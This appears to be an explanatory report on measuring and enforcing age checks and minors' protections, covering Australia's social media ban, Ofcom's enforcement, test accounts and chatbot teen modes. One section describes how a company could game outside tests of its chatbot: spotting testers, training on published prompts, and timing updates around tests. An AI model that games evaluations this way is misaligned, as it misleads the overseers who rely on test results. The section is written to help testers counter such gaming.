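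The best design combines the two methods. eSafety is following more than 4,000 children and families for two years, and Digital Watch's *Australia reviews children's social media ban* reports that the researchers will use surveys, interviews and smartphone data from volunteers. They could then estimate how many children hide their use. Suppose that 80% of the volunteers whose phones show social media use also admit it in the survey, and that 60% of all children admit it. The true share would be

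60% / 0.80 = 75%.

Children who volunteer their phone data probably have less to hide, so even 75% might be too low.

None of these instruments measures harm. eSafety saw no notable change in complaints of cyberbullying and image-based abuse involving under-16s' accounts in January and February compared with a year earlier. Complaints are an imperfect guide to harm, because children who fear losing their accounts may not report abuse. eSafety doesn't tell platforms that a complainant is under 16, to avoid discouraging children from reporting.

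### The practices behind Australia's investigations

Proving that a platform has not taken the reasonable steps required by law takes "more than simply demonstrating some children do still have accounts", according to eSafety's *Five social media platforms flagged for compliance issues*. The regulator has to show that a platform's systems were inadequate. Its March update lists these poor practices, without naming the platforms responsible:

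- At least one platform invited users who had already given an age under 16 to take a check that could raise it.
- Some allowed ten or more attempts at the same check, when recommended practice is no more than five.
- Some let users they suspected of being under 16 repeat a check they had already passed, instead of requiring a stronger one.
- Some made it hard for parents to report a child's account, for example by asking for a lawyer's letter to prove that they were the parent.
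- Some kept a reported account open if moderators found no sign in its activity that a child owned it.
- Most did not use an outside age check at or near sign-up.
- Some stopped a child who had entered an under-age birthday for only a few hours before letting them try another.
- Some used age prediction that seemed to take months to flag a child with confidence, and others used none.

Repeated attempts show how an accurate statistic can give a false impression. Suppose a face scan wrongly passes a 14-year-old one time in ten. If the attempts were independent, the chance of passing at least once in n attempts would be

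1 − 0.9^n,

which is 41% after five attempts and 72% after twelve. The same face tends to get similar estimates, so the real chance would be lower unless the child changed the lighting or put on make-up. Still, the company could truthfully publish an error rate of 10% while letting in a much larger share of the children who kept trying.

eSafety opened formal investigations into Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube. Its concerns came from the platforms' answers to its legal notices, its own tests, its surveys and more than 760 submissions and enquiries from the public. It gave priority to platforms with the most young users and with features linked to harm.

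By May, before any court case, the platform that had allowed numerous face scans a day had stopped, and some others had restricted or checked accounts whose owners had raised their stated age to 16 around the time the ban began. eSafety had not yet established whether these changes worked. It had hoped to decide on enforcement action by the middle of the year, but it had still not filed a case when the government said in October that it expected to sue.

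### What regulators can see

eSafety sent its first notices on 11 December 2025, the day after the ban began. eSafety's *Log 196 Document set* (2026) contains copies addressed to Kick, Snap and Google. Each company had a week to provide a first set of information and until 12 January to provide the rest. If the answer to a question was zero, the company had to write the number instead of "not applicable", and if it couldn't supply a figure, it had to explain why. False or misleading answers are a criminal offence. The questions themselves are blacked out, so outsiders can't tell what eSafety asked, let alone what the companies replied.

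The maximum penalty for not complying with a notice was A$825,000, one-sixtieth of the maximum for breaking the age limit. A company with damaging records could therefore have found it cheaper to withhold them. Enforcement is also slow. eSafety took three years to conclude a case against X Corp over a different notice, about child sexual abuse material. X Corp admitted liability and agreed to pay A$650,000.

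In June 2026, Prime Minister Albanese and Communications Minister Wells announced plans to double the penalty for ignoring a notice and to let eSafety demand evidence from app stores and suppliers of age checks (*Stronger powers and double the penalties for world-leading social media law*). A supplier could tell eSafety how many attempts at an age check a platform allowed each user, and eSafety could compare that with the platform's own account. By October the commissioner could also question current and former employees, according to 凤凰网's *违反未成年社交媒体禁令，澳大利亚将起诉脸书等五大平台* (2026), a Chinese report on a Bloomberg interview. Veronica Scott, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons, thought the new information powers would materially increase the risk of enforcement action.

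Ofcom, Britain's regulator, puts more of the burden of proof on companies by demanding evidence from services that rely on age prediction. Its *Use of Age Assurance Report 2026* (2026) adds that a service remains responsible for a check it buys from a supplier.

Even with these powers, a regulator can't obtain a figure that nobody has recorded. Most of the services that Ofcom questioned for its statutory report of July 2026 couldn't say how many appeals they had upheld. They could count completed checks, which had risen 23-fold in six months, but the rise doesn't show how many children passed. Lewis Silkin, a law firm, cites a survey of children in which, among those whom a service had asked to verify their age, the share who encountered a highly effective check rose from 25% in July 2025 to 43% in January 2026.

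Enforcement figures are another poor guide to compliance. Ofcom has opened 23 investigations into providers of 88 adult services. By 30 July, it had found seven providers, responsible for 31 services, in breach and fined them, according to its freedom-of-information reply, *enforcement of age assurance duties for online pornography providers* (2026). It had also sent 32 formal notices but had not had internet providers block any site. When asked how many providers or services it knew to be non-compliant, Ofcom referred to the same seven providers, because it makes a formal finding only after an investigation. The number of providers found in breach therefore depends on how many cases Ofcom has finished as well as how many companies break the rules. In Ofcom's device tracking, nearly half of the pornography services that children visited had no age check.

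Ofcom also refused to say how many of the seven had paid their fines. The law forbids it to disclose information about a business that it obtained through its powers, unless the business agrees or an exception applies. Ofcom gave the same reason for withholding information in its *id verification statistics*. eSafety won't release each platform's removal count while it investigates, because publication could damage a court case. That risk is a good reason to delay publication, but a weaker reason to keep the figures secret permanently. Once a case ends, a regulator could publish the figures, or let approved researchers analyse them under supervision if the law allowed it.

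### Test accounts and how companies can game them

KJR, the software testing company that led Australia's 2025 trial of age checks, later opened 50 accounts on nine of the ten platforms, giving an age of 16 each time. No platform asked for proof, according to The Next Web's *Australia's under-16 social media ban stumbles at the first age check*. ICTbusiness' *Australian Social Media Age Checks Still Ineffective* reports that no platform let testers register with a birth date that made them under 16.

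This is strong evidence that the platforms seldom checked ages at sign-up, but weaker evidence about any single platform, because each had only about six accounts. A platform that checked a third of new accounts at random would have a 9% chance of checking none of six. The test also can't show whether a platform would have flagged a real child a few weeks later based on the child's behaviour.

Outsiders need several kinds of account to test a restricted mode. An account with a teenager's real birthday shows how the mode behaves. One on which a teenager has claimed to be an adult shows whether the service detects teenagers who lie about their age, and adults' accounts show how often it wrongly restricts adults. Some accounts should be months old, because Common Sense Media received alerts only on accounts its testers had used for weeks. Adults can play teenagers in a chat, but testing how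 often a face scan mistakes a 14-year-old for an adult requires real teenagers and their parents' consent.

Testers also need enough prompts to notice a change after an update. Suppose a teen mode gives harmful answers to 5% of crisis prompts and a new model raises this to 8%. At the usual significance level, testers would need about 1,050 prompts each before and after the update to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. Using the same prompts both times could reduce that number. A long conversation counts as one trial, however many messages it contains, so testing the effect of conversation length takes much more work.

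A company that wanted to look good could identify testers by their network address or by the hundreds of crisis messages they send in an afternoon. It could also train its model on prompts that testers have published. Testers can respond by keeping some prompts secret, varying the wording and spreading the tests across many home internet connections. They should also test without warning, since a company that knows the date can delay a risky update until the test is over.

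Companies can manipulate their own results even more easily, and without reporting any false numbers. Suppose a chatbot has 10,000 conversations with teenagers, 100 of them about a crisis, and gives harmful answers in 20 of those 100. The company can report that 0.2% of conversations included harmful answers or that 20% of crisis conversations did.

### Testing the end of a pause and auditing a vetting scheme

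The test that ends a pause should give results for both the old and new versions, and it should include enough conversations to detect a rare fault. If an outside tester holds 300 conversations with the new version and gets no dangerous replies, the tester can be 95% confident that the true rate of such replies is below 1%. One dangerous reply would raise that limit to about 1.6%. The conversations have to resemble real use, and the company shouldn't see them beforehand.

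Trusted access is the hardest measure to check from outside. A rejected applicant can describe a refusal, but only the company knows how many people it admitted and what they did next. Auditors could take a random sample of applications and judge them again without seeing the company's decisions. With the company's agreement, they could also submit false applications to see how often impostors get in.

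To estimate undetected misuse, auditors could imitate it. Suppose they secretly run 20 approved accounts that behave like an attacker's, and the company's monitoring catches eight, or 40%. If the monitoring has also caught 12 real misusers, the total number is about

12 / 0.40 = 30.

Real attackers probably hide better than auditors do, which would make 30 an underestimate. Auditors also can't examine conversations that a company hasn't kept, and Anthropic has exempted some organisations from its data retention rule. Exempt organisations would need to store the records themselves and let an auditor examine them. The auditors would need vetting, because the records could describe unfixed software flaws.

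### Checking without keeping faces and documents

Deleting age data protects users from leaks, but it removes evidence. If a company deletes a selfie after a week, nobody can later find out whether the person in it was 14 or 18. Ofcom expects companies both to prove that their checks work and to comply with data protection law.

A company can measure the error rates of its age check without keeping images of millions of faces. It could recruit volunteers whose ages it has confirmed, test the check on them and then delete their images. If the check wrongly passes about 5% of 15-year-olds, about 1,800 volunteers of that age would be enough to measure that rate to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence. Volunteers may try less hard to fool the check than a child who wants an account, so researchers could ask some of them to try and pay those who succeed.

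Companies can also keep a record of the check without keeping the image. If a parent reports an account, the company needs to know that the account holder passed a face scan on the third attempt, so that it can ask for stronger proof this time.

Repeat sign-ups create a more serious conflict. To recognise a child who comes back under another name, a company has to keep some information about the child, such as a phone number or device identifier. It could store this in scrambled form for 90 days and then delete it, but it would miss children who wait longer and might block an older brother who uses the same tablet. A company that deletes everything immediately can't count returning children, so a low figure wouldn't show that few return.

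### What companies should publish

Five figures would let outsiders judge most measures for minors. Each needs a stated denominator, because a company could otherwise choose the one that makes its result look best.

| Figure | How to calculate it | What would distort it |
|---|---|---|
| Missed members | Share of known minors whom the service treats as adults | Testing only minors who give their real age |
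| Wrongly restricted users | Share of known adults whom it treats as minors | Counting only adults who complain |
| Appeals | Number made, upheld, rejected and abandoned, with the usual waiting time | Leaving out people who have no way to appeal |
| Repeat sign-ups | Share of removed users who open another account within 90 days | Reporting only the attempts that the company stopped |
| Harmful answers per mode | Share of harmful answers to the same prompts in the teen and adult versions, in short and long conversations | Mixing crisis prompts with ordinary ones |

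OpenAI already publishes part of the last figure in its system cards, which include scores for answers to minors in difficult conversations. It should also publish the adult version's scores on the same cases and the share of harmless questions each version refuses.

Companies should publish how many members of the protected group a measure misses together with how many other users it wrongly restricts. Otherwise, a company could adopt a stricter setting and report only that it missed fewer minors, even if it also restricted many more adults, as in the earlier example of a chatbot with 10 million users.

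For trusted access, the company should publish the number of applications, approvals and refusals for each tier, broken down by country and type of applicant, and the number of accounts removed for misuse. When it pauses access, it should publish the condition for ending the pause and the results of the test of whether that condition has been met.

Companies can object that publishing such figures helps the people the checks are meant to stop. If a company revealed that its face scan passes 15% of 14-year-olds and its document check passes 1%, children would choose the face scan. The company could avoid this by publishing one overall rate and giving the breakdown to a regulator, but the public would then have to rely on the regulator to notice a weak check. Children can often find the weak check anyway, because a trick that works soon spreads among classmates.
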